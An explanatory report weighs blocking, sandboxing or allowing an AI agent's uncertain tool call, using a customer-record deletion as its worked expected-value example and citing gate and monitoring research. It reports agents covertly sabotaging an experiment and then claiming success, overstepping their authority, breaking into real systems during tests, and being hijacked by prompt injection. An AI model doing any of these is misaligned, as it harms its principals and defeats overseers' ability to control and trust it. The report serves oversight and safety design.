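# Blocking, sandboxing or allowing an uncertain action by an AI agent

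## The three options and the example used throughout

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by choosing actions in a loop, seeing the result of each action before it chooses the next. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for a person to read, an agent also sends emails, pays invoices and deletes records, and it occasionally proposes an action that nobody wanted. Whoever oversees the agent can block a doubtful action, run it first in an isolated copy of the system, or let it happen. Running it in a copy takes time and money but gives the overseer information. The value of that information depends on how likely the action is to be wrong, how much damage it would do, whether anyone could undo it, and how far the overseer can trust the copy's results.

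The example used throughout this report is an AI agent whose job is to tidy a company's customer database. It asks to delete 12,000 records that it describes as inactive. The company is the agent's principal, meaning the person or organisation it acts for. Nobody at the company has looked through the records, and nobody is sure the agent is right.

### From request to effect

An agent's language model can only produce text, so developers give it tools, which are functions in ordinary software that read or change something outside the model. The model can't run a tool itself and must request it with a tool call. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model emits a structured request, other code runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same process in five steps: the application gives the model a list of available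 tools, receives a tool call, executes the code, sends the output back, and receives either a final answer or another call.

The office agent's call consists of the name of a deletion function and its arguments, perhaps a list of record numbers or a filter such as "no login for 24 months". The records disappear only when the company's own application reads and executes the call, so the company can still intervene after the model has written it. Customers can't always do this, because some tools, such as web search, run on the model provider's servers and have usually finished by the time the customer's application learns of the operation.

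A gate is the software or person that decides what happens to a tool call before it takes effect. In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) describe a gate that suspends the agent as soon as a call appears and extracts all the text from the call's arguments. It scans that text for 22 known patterns of attack or data leakage, checks the call against the operator's policies, and returns "allow", "block" or "pending". The checks took a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the seconds a model takes to reply. Yuan, Su and Zhao argue that monitoring software is no substitute because it records calls afterwards, too late to stop a deletion.

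A call marked "pending" goes to a human reviewer. GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, part of the documentation for its software-development platform, describes a similar arrangement. By default, read-only tools run freely, while tools that write or delete bring up a card on which the user approves or rejects the action. The user then acts as the gate, which is not a fourth option because the user still has to decide what happens to the call, and users are poor at this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of such prompts. In an accompanying experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their routine prompts. They caught it 13.6% of the time, while an automated gate caught 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own projects,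 but the gap is wide.

Gates of either kind often work with little information. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026) points out that a gateway between agent and tools receives requests and responses but not the agent's reasoning, or even the user's original instruction unless someone passes it along. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated gate that is given the user's messages and the agent's calls but deliberately not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot use them to influence the gate into a bad decision. Such a gate would receive a request to delete 12,000 records and the instruction to tidy the database, but not the contents of the records.

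### Blocking, sandboxing and allowing

Blocking means that the call never runs. The agent receives a refusal and may try another route or stop. If the action was right and there is no other way to do the job, the principal loses the action's whole benefit, written B. Often there is another way, and the loss is smaller. Anthropic says that a wrongful block in its coding agent results in a single retry. Small losses still add up over many calls, and *AgentWall* (2026) starts its design from the observation that a gate that blocked everything would make the agent pointless.

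Allowing means the call runs on the real system immediately. This option results in the smallest loss when the action is right, but when the action is wrong, the principal bears L, the expected loss after any attempt at recovery.

The word "sandboxing" covers two practices. A sandbox is an isolated environment in which a call can run without changing the real system; *Beyond Training* (2026) defines the mechanism in much the same terms. Many developers use a sandbox for containment, which means the agent does all its work inside it. Anthropic calls this safe but laborious, since every new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation. Containment doesn't help the office agent, because its task is to change the real customer database. The other practice is rehearsal, which is what "sandboxing" means in the rest of this report. The call runs on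 a copy, a person or program inspects the outcome, and the gate then blocks or allows the real call. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, lists "dry-run" and "staged execution" among the safeguards that developers now combine.

A rehearsal therefore postpones the choice between blocking and allowing, and the principal loses c on each run, including the loss from delay. The run is wasted if the gate would have made the same decision whatever the result. The result can also be wrong. If the run fails to flag a wrong action, the gate allows it and the principal suffers the full loss as well as c. If the run flags a right action, the gate blocks it and the principal loses both B and c.

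Flags need to cover more than failed commands. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) models a tool call as a step from one state of the environment to the next. Its software keeps the new state if the call executes successfully and restores the old one if the call fails. This protects well against a command that crashes halfway, but not against a deletion of the wrong 12,000 records, which executes successfully. To catch that mistake, a person or another program has to compare the altered copy with what the company wanted, for instance by checking whether any of the deleted customers had open orders.

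### Why the action may be wrong

An action is wrong if the agent's principal, fully informed, would not want it to happen, so the text of a tool call is not enough to tell whether the action is wrong. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that the harm lies in the relation between the authority an agent exercises and the authority it was granted, and that the output does not contain this relation. For example, a deletion that would be right if the company had asked for a purge is wrong if it asked only for a list of candidates for deletion.

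An honest mistake could have led the office agent to a wrong deletion. It may have counted every customer without a recent login as inactive, when some order by telephone. Anthropic distinguishes agents that misjudge how far an action reaches from "overeager" agents, which understand the goal but go further than the user would approve. Both can happen without an attacker, and both count as honest mistakes here because the agent is working on the task it was given and has nothing to hide. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) examines how agents trained to be helpful respond to ordinary errors in their surroundings, and describes a drift from reliable work into unguided exploration that includes harmful actions.

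The deletion might also start with an outsider. In a prompt injection, someone plants an instruction in material that the agent reads, such as a web page or a customer's message, and the agent follows it. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls the result agent hijacking. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, attributes the weakness to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data, because both reach the model as text. Yuan and colleagues give the example of an agent that, while summarising customer feedback, finds an instruction hidden in a comment and issues a database command that destroys the audit log.

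Finally, the agent may have an undisclosed aim of its own. It might want a few particular records gone and include them among thousands that really are inactive. The evidence comes mainly from simulations. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, placed models in a fictional AI laboratory as an agent that had objected to the next experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In the run they describe at length, it replaced a data file so that the procedure had no effect, then reported success. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once in 20 runs, and ten other models never did in 200. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, so the rates do not carry over to ordinary office work. Real use has so far produced weaker evidence of such aims. When Anthropic investigated four incidents in which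 its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, it found recklessness and biased reasoning but no goals beyond the assigned task.

All of these routes can end in an identical tool call, so *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) sorts some harms by root cause rather than surface behaviour. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) similarly separates actions that follow planted instructions from harmful actions that originate in the agent itself. To find the cause, an investigator has to look beyond the call, and where to look depends on the route.

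An honest mistake is usually visible because the agent's written reasoning contains the false assumption and the effect of the call contradicts the task. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) uses that reasoning to distinguish harm the agent planned from harm it caused by mistake while pursuing a harmless goal. A person or a scanning program can also find a prompt injection, because the planted sentence is in a document the agent has read.

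An undisclosed aim leaves much less evidence. In the simulated laboratory, the sabotaged job finished normally and its logs showed no errors. Lynch and colleagues therefore considered what the model appeared to believe, which alternatives it had, what it wrote in its reasoning, and how its behaviour changed in slightly different runs. They treated the written reasoning with caution, and Anthropic's experience supports that caution. The company first explained its incidents by saying that the models sincerely believed they were in a simulation, because the models kept writing that they were. It later withdrew this explanation as too strong. In the most serious incident, the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet at about 1% of its steps. When Anthropic showed the same tool outputs one at a time to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from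 real systems.

A gate should block an action known to be wrong, whatever the cause, but the cause affects what a rehearsal can reveal. If a filter is mistaken, customers with open orders will be missing from the copy, whereas a hidden aim may produce a copy that looks just as it should. Any single figure for how many wrong actions a sandbox catches is therefore an average of rates that differ greatly by cause.

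### One call or a continued run

A rehearsal can stop after the proposed call or continue past it. In a single-call run, the gate executes the call on the copy and examines what changed. The agent has already written the call, so it takes no further part. In a continued run, the agent keeps working in the sandbox for many steps, receiving simulated results and basing its next actions on them. A continued run shows where the agent's plan is heading, but it takes more time and compute and needs a copy that responds credibly to whatever the agent tries. It also gives the agent more opportunity to notice that it is in a sandbox and act differently.

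Which of them an overseer needs depends on which step causes the harm. The office agent's deletion does all its damage in one call, so running that call on a copy of the database is enough to see the damage. In the simulated laboratory sabotage, the decisive call placed a file of the correct format in a storage folder, and the harm came later, when the experiment loaded the file. A rehearsal of that call alone would have shown only one more file in the folder.

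An agent's behavior can also change within a few steps. In reruns of the most serious incident, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns followed the reminder. A check made directly after the reminder would have made the agent seem much more likely to stop than it was three turns later.

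### The figures

The example uses the following figures. They are invented for illustration, and no real system supplied them.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of the deletion if it is right | B | $200 of staff time |
| Full harm if it is wrong and recovery fails | H | $50,000 |
| Probability, before any sandbox run, that it is wrong | p | 2% |
| Cost of one sandbox run, including delay | c | $5 |
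| Detection rate: share of wrong actions that a run flags | d | 90% |
| False alarm rate: share of right actions that a run flags | f | 5% |
| Cost of a successful recovery, where recovery is possible | C | $1,000 |

The sandbox run executes a single call on a copy of the customer database. Its detection rate of 90% means that it would flag 90 of 100 wrong deletions of this kind. The probability that a flagged deletion is wrong is a different quantity, which also depends on p.

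The example has two versions. In the first, the deletion is permanent, so the expected loss L from a wrong deletion is the full harm H. In the second, the company can restore the records within 30 days, and a successful restoration costs $1,000. The probability that restoration succeeds, written r, depends partly on whether anyone notices within the 30 days that the wrong customers are missing.

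## When a sandbox run is worth its cost

Suppose the company faced the same request many times, with the same doubts each time. It could then compare blocking, sandboxing and allowing by the average amount of money each would bring in. Blocking counts as zero because it leaves the database unchanged. The staff time that a correct deletion would have saved counts as a missed gain.

### The value of each option

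If the gate allows the deletion, the company gains B with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p. On average, allowing yields

(1 − p)B − pL

The expected value of allowing a call is above zero only when p is below B/(B + L). With no further evidence, the company should allow a call below that threshold and block a call above it. For the permanent deletion, the threshold is $200/$50,200, or 0.40%, so the company would have to be 99.6% sure that the deletion was right, but it is only 98% sure. Allowing the deletion would save an expected $196 of staff time but lose an expected $1,000, for an average net loss of $804.

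If the gate sandboxes the call first, it allows the real deletion after a clean run and blocks it after a flagged one. There are four possible outcomes.

| The deletion is | The run is | The gate | Probability | Result before the cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Clean | Allows | 93.1% | +$200 |
| Right | Flagged | Blocks | 4.9% | $0 |
| Wrong | Clean | Allows | 0.2% | −$50,000 |
| Wrong | Flagged | Blocks | 1.8% | $0 |

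Right deletions bring in $186.20 on average. The wrong deletions that the run misses cost $100 and the run itself costs $5, which leaves $81.20. In general, sandboxing yields

(1 − p)(1 − f)B − p(1 − d)L − c

Sandboxing is therefore the best option here, and would remain so at any cost below $86.20 a run. No check of this deletion can be worth more than $196, the value of a perfect check that flagged every wrong deletion and no right one. With such a check, the company would carry out the 98% of deletions that were right and lose nothing on the rest.

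### The band in which a run pays

Setting the sandbox formula equal to each of the other two gives the range of p in which a run pays for itself. Sandboxing beats allowing when p is above

(fB + c) / (fB + dL)

and beats blocking when p is below

((1 − f)B − c) / ((1 − f)B + (1 − d)L)

For the permanent deletion, these limits are about 0.03% and 3.6%. Below the lower limit, wrong deletions are too rare to justify the run and its false alarms. Above the upper limit, the run misses too many wrong deletions for a clean result to be reassuring. If an agent recognises the sandbox and behaves better there, d falls and the upper limit falls too.

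Any estimate of p within the band, from 0.03% to 3.6%, leads to the same decision, so an overseer who can't tell 1% from 3% can still choose correctly.

The decision looks quite different if the company can restore the records, because L then falls to $3,450. This figure is a weighted average of the modest cost of a successful recovery and the cost of the full harm, which has only a small chance of occurring.

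| | Permanent (L = $50,000) | Recoverable (L = $3,450) |
|---|---|---|
| Allow, at p = 2% | −$804 | +$127 |
| Block | $0 | $0 |
| Sandbox, at p = 2% | +$81 | +$174 |
| Allow-or-block line | 0.40% | 5.5% |
| Sandboxing is best for p between | 0.03% and 3.6% | 0.5% and 35% |
| Value of perfect information, at p = 2% | $196 | $69 |

Sandboxing yields more when the deletion is recoverable, but the run itself adds less. Without it, the company would allow the recoverable deletion and expect $127, so the run adds only $47. The company would block a permanent deletion and get nothing, so in that case the run adds the full $81.

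By the same formulas, if p stays at 2%, the company should allow the deletion outright when the harm L is below about $820, sandbox it when L is between $820 and $90,600, and block it without a run when L is higher. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this pattern holds generally for a check that is sometimes mistaken and not too expensive. The paper studies agents that rely on stored information, such as a customer's address saved 60 days ago. An agent can reasonably use the address unchecked to post some printed documents, but should confirm it before shipping something valuable. If the stakes are high enough, the agent should decline without checking, because even a confirmation from an imperfect check wouldn't justify acting. If the check is perfect and cheap enough, it is worth running however high the stakes are.

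### Evidence that cannot change the decision

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a deletion is wrong after the sandbox run. Of 1,000 deletions like this one, suppose 20 are wrong and 980 are right. The run flags 18 of the wrong ones and mistakenly flags 49 of the right ones. So 18 of the 67 flagged deletions are wrong (27%), as are 2 of the 933 unflagged ones (0.21%).

A clean run therefore lowers the permanent deletion's chance of error below its 0.40% threshold, and the gate can allow it. If the run flags the deletion, that chance rises to 27%. Most flagged deletions are correct, but 27% is far above the threshold, which is so low because a mistake does 250 times as much harm as a success does good.

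The run has value only because its two results lead to different decisions. If p were 0.01%, a flag would raise it only to 0.18%, and the gate should still allow the deletion. If p were 5%, a clean run would lower it only to 0.55%, and the gate should still block. In both cases the company would waste its $5. At 5%, a gate that allowed the deletion after a clean run would do worse, losing about $75 on average.

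Ronald Howard gave this principle its standard form in *Information Value Theory* (1966). He considered a company bidding for a contract and asked what it should pay a clairvoyant to reveal its rivals' lowest bid. The information is worth the increase in the company's expected profit from choosing its bid after learning that figure.

On average, a check doesn't make a given action any safer. The deletion has a 0.21% chance of being wrong after 93.3% of runs and a 27% chance after the other 6.7%, which averages out to the original 2%. Wang and colleagues show that a gate that scored checks by how much safer they make the action would never give one a positive score, and so would never run one.

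Two checks can be worth buying together when neither is worth buying alone. At p = 5%, one clean run is not enough to allow the permanent deletion. A second clean result from a check with the same accuracy and price would lower the probability to 0.06%, well below the threshold for allowing it. If the company paid for the second check only after a clean first one, it would gain about $137 on average. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Repeating the same test on the same copy would miss the same customers, but a phone call to the sales team might identify them.

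Wang and colleagues use a gate that normally looks one check ahead. When they extended this to two checks on their development data, the share of safe actions the gate carried out rose from 17% to 100%, and it still let no harmful ones through.

### Tests against simpler rules

The evidence that this kind of calculation improves on simpler rules comes from simulations. Wang and colleagues tested their gate in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment in which agents send messages and change phone settings. The gate spent 33.9% less on checking than a version that chose its checks in advance, and neither let a harmful action through. In a separate experiment, they changed only the size of the loss, keeping the action and the stored information the same. The gate checked none of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium ones and 62.8% of the high ones. A version that ignored the size of the loss made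 harmful mistakes in 64.2% of both medium-loss and high-loss cases. The gate made none at high loss but had the same 64.2% rate at medium loss. In another environment, AppWorld, the gate let harmful actions through in 7.89% of cases, only slightly less than the 8.42% for the version that chose its checks in advance.

*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can handle each call in six ways: run it directly, verify it, run it in a sandbox, ask the user to clarify, seek human approval or abstain. The system multiplies the call's chance of failure by the size of the consequence, adjusts the result for how much each option would reduce it, and adds the option's cost. In simulated 20-step tasks, a gate that ranked calls by uncertainty alone allowed at least one seriously harmful failure in 14.75% of tasks, compared with 7.02% for CASEL on the same budget. When the researchers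 removed the sandbox and human approval, leaving only verification, CASEL's rate rose to 15.53%.

A much simpler rule, which ranks calls by probability times consequence and gives the highest-ranked calls the strongest available treatment, did about as well. Under this rule, 5.82% of tasks had serious failures, though 45% more actions went to a human. The main improvement therefore came from taking consequences into account, and the finer cost comparison mostly saved reviewers' time.

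The researchers assumed rather than measured how well each option works. They set the sandbox to remove 85% of failures, and halving the effectiveness of every option raised CASEL's rate to 21%. Their cost formula also omits false alarms, which in the office example cost the company about $10 a run. They allow sandboxing only for reversible changes or tools that offer a dry run, so CASEL would probably send a permanent deletion to a person. A company with a faithful copy of its database doesn't need that restriction, because the sandbox run never touches the real records.

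### Withholding a decision

The gate in the example blocks every call it flags. It could instead leave the decision to someone better informed. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for doing this in pattern recognition. A classifier can reject a doubtful pattern rather than risk a wrong answer, and it should do so when the probability of its most likely answer falls below a threshold. The threshold depends on how harmful an error is relative to a rejection. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with this model. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) give the example of tumour diagnosis, where a misdiagnosis does severe harm and a reliable answer requires an expert.

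For the office agent, rejecting a flagged deletion and sending it for review makes sense when the review costs less than the benefit it is likely to recover. A flagged deletion has a 73% chance of being right, so blocking it forgoes $146 on average. Suppose an employee could check the records without error for $120. Reviewing every uncertain deletion, with no sandbox, would yield $76 on average, slightly less than the $81 from the sandbox alone. Using the sandbox and reviewing only the deletions it flags would yield $83. If the review cost $50, the company should skip the sandbox and review everything. These figures assume that the reviewer makes no mistakes, but the users who approved 97% of their coding agent's prompts clearly made some.

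The threshold depends on accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of input. A gate could likewise use different thresholds for deletions, payments and emails if the size of the error in its estimates differed between them.

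An agent could in principle withhold its own doubtful actions, so that the gate would not have to handle them. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one version of each pair, while a single added detail makes acting wrong in the other. In one example, the agent is asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. A careful agent would check that a seat was available before cancelling. The benchmark also documents agents that take the irreversible step and acknowledge the problem only afterwards.

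### Waiting before an irreversible act

Waiting can also provide information. If the company left the records alone for a month, some of the supposedly inactive customers might place an order. Economists call the value of waiting before an irreversible step "option value" or "quasi-option value". Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry developed it independently the same year.

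Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument with a piece of land that its owner can develop now or later. Development is permanent, and by the second period the owner will know how much the land is worth in each state. An owner who develops now is committed for both periods. An owner who waits can pick the better use once the facts are in, so the expected future benefit of waiting is the average of the best choices. An analyst who forgets about the coming information works out the average benefit of each use and picks the higher one. The average of the best choices is never smaller than the best of the averages, and the difference between them is the option value:

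E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop])

where E stands for the average over everything the owner might learn. Nothing in the argument requires the owner to dislike risk.

Suppose that waiting a month would show whether the permanent deletion was right. The company would then delete in 98% of cases, for an expected gain of $196. If it ignored what it would learn, it would compare an expected −$804 from deleting with zero from not deleting, and would never delete. The option value is therefore $196, the same as the value of perfect information. This agrees with Fisher's conclusion that option value is the value of information to someone who has not yet taken the irreversible step.

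The OECD lists uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn as the three conditions for a quasi-option value. The chance to learn is the easiest to take for granted. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whatever the owner did. Some of what the company needs to know would not arrive that way. For example, waiting will not reveal that a billing program breaks when certain records are missing, but a run on a copy could reveal it in minutes.

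The original result holds for all-or-nothing choices such as this deletion, but it is less certain when a decision-maker can choose how much to commit. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for holding back applies more widely than economists had thought, though it fails for decision-makers who are very reluctant to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

The cost of a sandbox run, c, includes the cost of delay. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, concludes that a firm should make an irreversible investment only once waiting costs more than the expected value of the information it would gain. If the run held up other work and c rose to $60, the company should still sandbox the permanent deletion, because a run is worth $86 in that case. It should allow the recoverable deletion immediately, because a run is worth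 only $52.

Sometimes blocking is harmful. Suppose the company must erase inactive customers' records by midnight or pay a $5,000 fine. An overseer who treats blocking as the safe default here has left the fine out of B. With the fine included, a correct deletion is worth $5,200 more than a block, and the line for the permanent deletion rises from 0.40% to 9.4%. Allowing would be worth about $4,100 more than blocking, and a sandbox run that finished before midnight would be worth about $4,700 more. If the run can't finish by then, it would be worth only the original $81, and the company should delete at once.

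### Comparing choices from the same moment

To check such calculations against real behaviour, an overseer needs to know what would have happened under the options the gate didn't choose. Ordinary logs don't contain this. *ToolGate* (2026) observes that an agent's record after a proposed call shows what followed from making the call or skipping it, but not both.

In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by cloning the environment. They stopped agents at 1,036 decision points in ToolSandbox and made one copy of the environment for each available choice. The choices were to ask the user, look something up, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. In each copy, the agent had to follow the assigned choice for one turn and could then finish the task as it liked. The researchers scored the 3,115 resulting outcomes by task success, minus penalties for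 the interaction and for any irreversible action taken without the required authorisation.

In the branches, the choice made no difference at 12.6% of the decision points. A selector with perfect knowledge would have chosen differently from the best single fixed policy at 47.2% of them, so all of the possible improvement over that policy would come from about half of the decisions.

Liu and colleagues trained a small model on the branches to choose for the agent. It captured 8.3% of that possible improvement on held-out tasks from the pool used in development, and none on 89 unfamiliar families of tasks. When the model controlled the agent throughout a task, the agent's overall score fell by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the model handed back control after making the same choice three times in a row, the score rose by 0.03, but the margin of error includes zero once the calculation allows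 for related tasks. Unauthorised irreversible actions also became more frequent, and the researchers say that theirs is not a safety result.

The study found that a single run was a poor guide to the value of a choice, a difficulty that applies to any sandbox in which an agent keeps working. The researchers repeated the cloning three times with the model's deliberate randomness switched off, and the best choice still changed at 345 of the 725 decision points they could compare. An overseer who relies on one continued run may therefore be acting largely on chance, but running several multiplies c.

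The other difficulty arose on a second benchmark, with retail and airline tasks. To save money, the researchers stopped each branch after a fixed number of turns, but the benchmark scored every unfinished task as zero. Handing over to a human was the only choice that ended the task properly, so the trained model chose it at all 6,771 decisions. The researchers traced this to the cutoff and discarded the result. A sandbox that stops early could mislead a gate in the same way, by making every unfinished plan look like a failure.

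### When one loss could be ruinous

All of these averages apply only if the company survives to collect them. Ole Peters's coin game shows how a player can lose money despite a favourable average. Heads multiplies the player's money by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. As *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts, the average factor is 1.05, which suggests growth of 5% a round. But a player who starts with $100 and gets one head and one tail ends up with $90, and in a long game nearly everyone's money dwindles towards nothing. The average grows only because a few players become enormously rich. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) argues that a positive expected value is misleading here because a single gambler can't draw on the other players' winnings.

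The objection is sound when gains and losses compound, but much weaker when they add up. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, propose averaging growth over time instead of averaging over many gamblers. This gives the ordinary expected value when amounts add up, but when they compound it is equivalent to valuing wealth by its logarithm, so a loss is more serious the larger it is relative to the company's wealth.

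The logarithm hardly changes the decision for a company with $1 million, since a sandbox run on the permanent deletion is then worth about $79 rather than $81. A company with less than about $68,000 should instead block the deletion without a run, because the 0.2% chance of missing a $50,000 mistake outweighs the staff time a run would save. The ruin objection therefore matters to a small firm that could lose most of what it has, but most larger firms can use the simple formulas for a loss of this size.

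Logarithms become unworkable when a loss could take everything, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The rule would forbid any action with even a one-in-a-billion chance of bankruptcy, leaving an agent unable to do much. Putting a price on the run is also harder for a company that dislikes risk. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes the expected rise in the company's utility from the most the company would pay for the information, and advises against using the rise in utility to compare the value of information between different decisions.

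A cap on the chance of a large loss is easier to apply. Wang and colleagues' gate lets an action proceed only if both its expected loss is acceptable and its chance of a loss above a set size is below a limit, which was 5% in their main experiment. The office deletion would pass that limit after a clean run, because its chance of error is then 0.21%. A company that could not survive a $50,000 loss might set the limit at 0.1% and block the deletion despite its positive expected value. Over 100 such deletions, each with its own sandbox run, the chance of at least one $50,000 mistake rises to 18%.

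In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, a cumulative risk budget raised the share of tasks with a serious failure from 7.02% to 11.82% with the same amount of computing. Under such a budget, the gate adds up the risk of everything it has allowed and becomes stricter when the total reaches a limit. After that point, the gate used its checks on low-risk actions that happened to come late in the task.

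The company can also limit the loss by deleting the records in batches. If the harm is proportional to the number of records, deleting 600 at a time puts $2,500 at risk in each batch instead of $50,000 all at once. One sandbox run can still cover all 12,000 records, and the company can stop if customers from the first batch complain.

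## Estimating the chance that an action is wrong

So far, the 2% chance that the office agent's deletion is wrong has been an assumption. The company has to estimate it from records of earlier calls and from what it knows about this one. The estimate can be rough, because sandboxing is the best choice for the permanent deletion whenever the chance is between 0.03% and 3.6%. But some of the most readily available figures would give an estimate outside that range.

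### Base rates

An estimate should start from the base rate, the share of earlier calls of the same kind that turned out to be wrong. The group of earlier calls has to be narrow enough for its members to carry similar risks and large enough to give a meaningful rate. The agent's deletions of more than 1,000 records would be a suitable group, but all tool calls would be too broad because many of them only read data. An employee then has to check a random sample from the group, because looking only at deletions that led to complaints would show little about the rest.

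A company without such records might use a published rate instead. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. For each task, the researchers wrote a contract containing the principal's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and a list of actions that go beyond the instruction. They counted a run as exceeding authority if the agent took any listed action, whether or not harm followed. In the paper's opening example, a user asks which emails she could delete, and the agent deletes some of them.

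The researchers ran 286 tasks with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, making 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations, and more reasoning effort made no overall difference. A human who checked 100 of the runs agreed with the automated judge on 97.

This is a good test of how agents overstep, but it can't supply a base rate. All the tasks are based on 44 documented cases in which an agent overstepped, and each task puts some pressure on the agent to do the same. The rate is also per run, and each run contains many calls. On the other hand, the test could undercount, because it left out any overstep missing from the contract's list. An unauthorised action also isn't always wrong in this report's sense, since the user might have been glad to lose those emails. A company that used 19.2% as its p would block the permanent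 deletion without a sandbox run, and would give up the $81 that sandboxing is worth when p is 2%.

Figures from real use can mislead in the same way. Anthropic examined sessions of its coding agent that ran under automated approval and that its safety system had already flagged. It reports that 2.4% of them contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. The rate among all sessions is presumably much lower.

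Comparisons within a benchmark may carry over to other settings better than its overall rate. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, agents that consulted the principal before finishing overstepped 14.0% of the time, against 21.6% for the others. The researchers don't claim that asking caused the difference, and estimating p doesn't require that it did. If the same pattern held in the office, learning that the agent had asked a question first would lower p from 2% to about 1.4%.

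### Updating on the details of the call

Suppose 1% of the office agent's earlier bulk deletions were wrong. The company also knows some details of this deletion and can use Bayes' rule to account for them. A 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by how common that evidence is among wrong deletions divided by how common it is among right ones. The shares below are invented, like the example's other figures.

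| Evidence | Wrong deletions with it | Right deletions with it | Factor | p so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet (base rate) | | | | 1.0% |
| The user asked only for a tidy database | 60% | 30% | 2 | 2.0% |
| The agent chose the filter itself | 80% | 40% | 2 | 3.9% |
| The billing system also uses these records | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 5.7% |
| The agent has read no emails or web pages | 30% | 90% | 1/3 | 2.0% |

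Multiplying the factors assumes that the pieces of evidence occur independently among wrong deletions and also among right ones. Here they probably don't, because a user who asks vaguely leaves the agent to choose the filter. If the agent's choice of filter adds no further evidence once the company knows the request was vague, the estimate falls to 1%, but the decision is still to sandbox.

Existing gates use much the same evidence. Anthropic instructs the classifier in its coding agent to treat everything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to clean up some branches, which are separate lines of work on a program, doesn't authorise deleting them in bulk. In one incident, the user's request to cancel a job was clear enough, but the agent guessed which job to cancel by picking the one with the most similar name.

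An argument's origin matters most when outsiders can write what the agent reads. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must pay an invoice to account B, but the invoice contains a line redirecting the payment to account C. The amount may come from the invoice, but the recipient has to come from the user. A list of approved recipients can't always make this distinction. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) describes an email address that users legitimately write to in some tasks and attackers exploit in others. A gate that checks only the address must either let the attacks through or break the users' tasks.

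Some harm does not show up in any of this evidence. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that Anthropic's classifier allowed because they were exactly what the user had requested. One ran a compiled deployment tool, which also overwrote the project's source code. The other ran a database update that also dropped three tables. These effects became visible only when the researchers ran the commands in a sandbox and reported the changes.

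### From a score to a probability

Many gates rely on a model that gives each call a risk score between 0 and 1. Until someone compares these scores with outcomes, they can at best rank calls from less to more suspicious, so a score of 0.02 may not mean a 2% chance that the call is wrong. *Parallax* (2026) reports an extreme case. A classifier that had learned to recognise the wording of prompt injections labelled 14 of 50 legitimate actions by an agent as injections, with a confidence of 1.00.

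A score is calibrated if about 2% of the calls that score 0.02 turn out to be wrong, and likewise for every other value. To check this, the company needs past calls with known outcomes that played no part in training the model. It sorts them into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of calls that were wrong. *ProbGuard* (2026), which estimates the risk of a language model's replies, uses two standard summaries of the mismatch. Adapted to tool calls, they are:

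Brier score = average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a wrong call and 0 for a right one

Expected calibration error = average gap between mean score and share wrong, weighted by the number of calls in each bin

If the scores are off, the company can correct them without retraining the model. A common method, Platt scaling, passes each score s through an S-shaped curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

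a and b are the values that best fit a set of known outcomes. *NEXUS* (2026), a gate for tool calls, reduced its calibration error from 0.085 to 0.013 this way. Its original scores were overconfident in the middle of the range.

An error of 1.3 percentage points (0.013) hardly matters when a gate only has to separate 30% risks from 70% risks, but it is more than three times the 0.40% threshold between allowing and blocking the permanent deletion. The usual ten equal bins also group everything from 0% to 10% together, so a gate could show no calibration error while giving the same score to a deletion with a 0.03% chance of being wrong and one with a 5% chance. The company would need much narrower bins at the low end and a great many cases to fill them, since only about one call in 250 is wrong in a bin around 0.4%.

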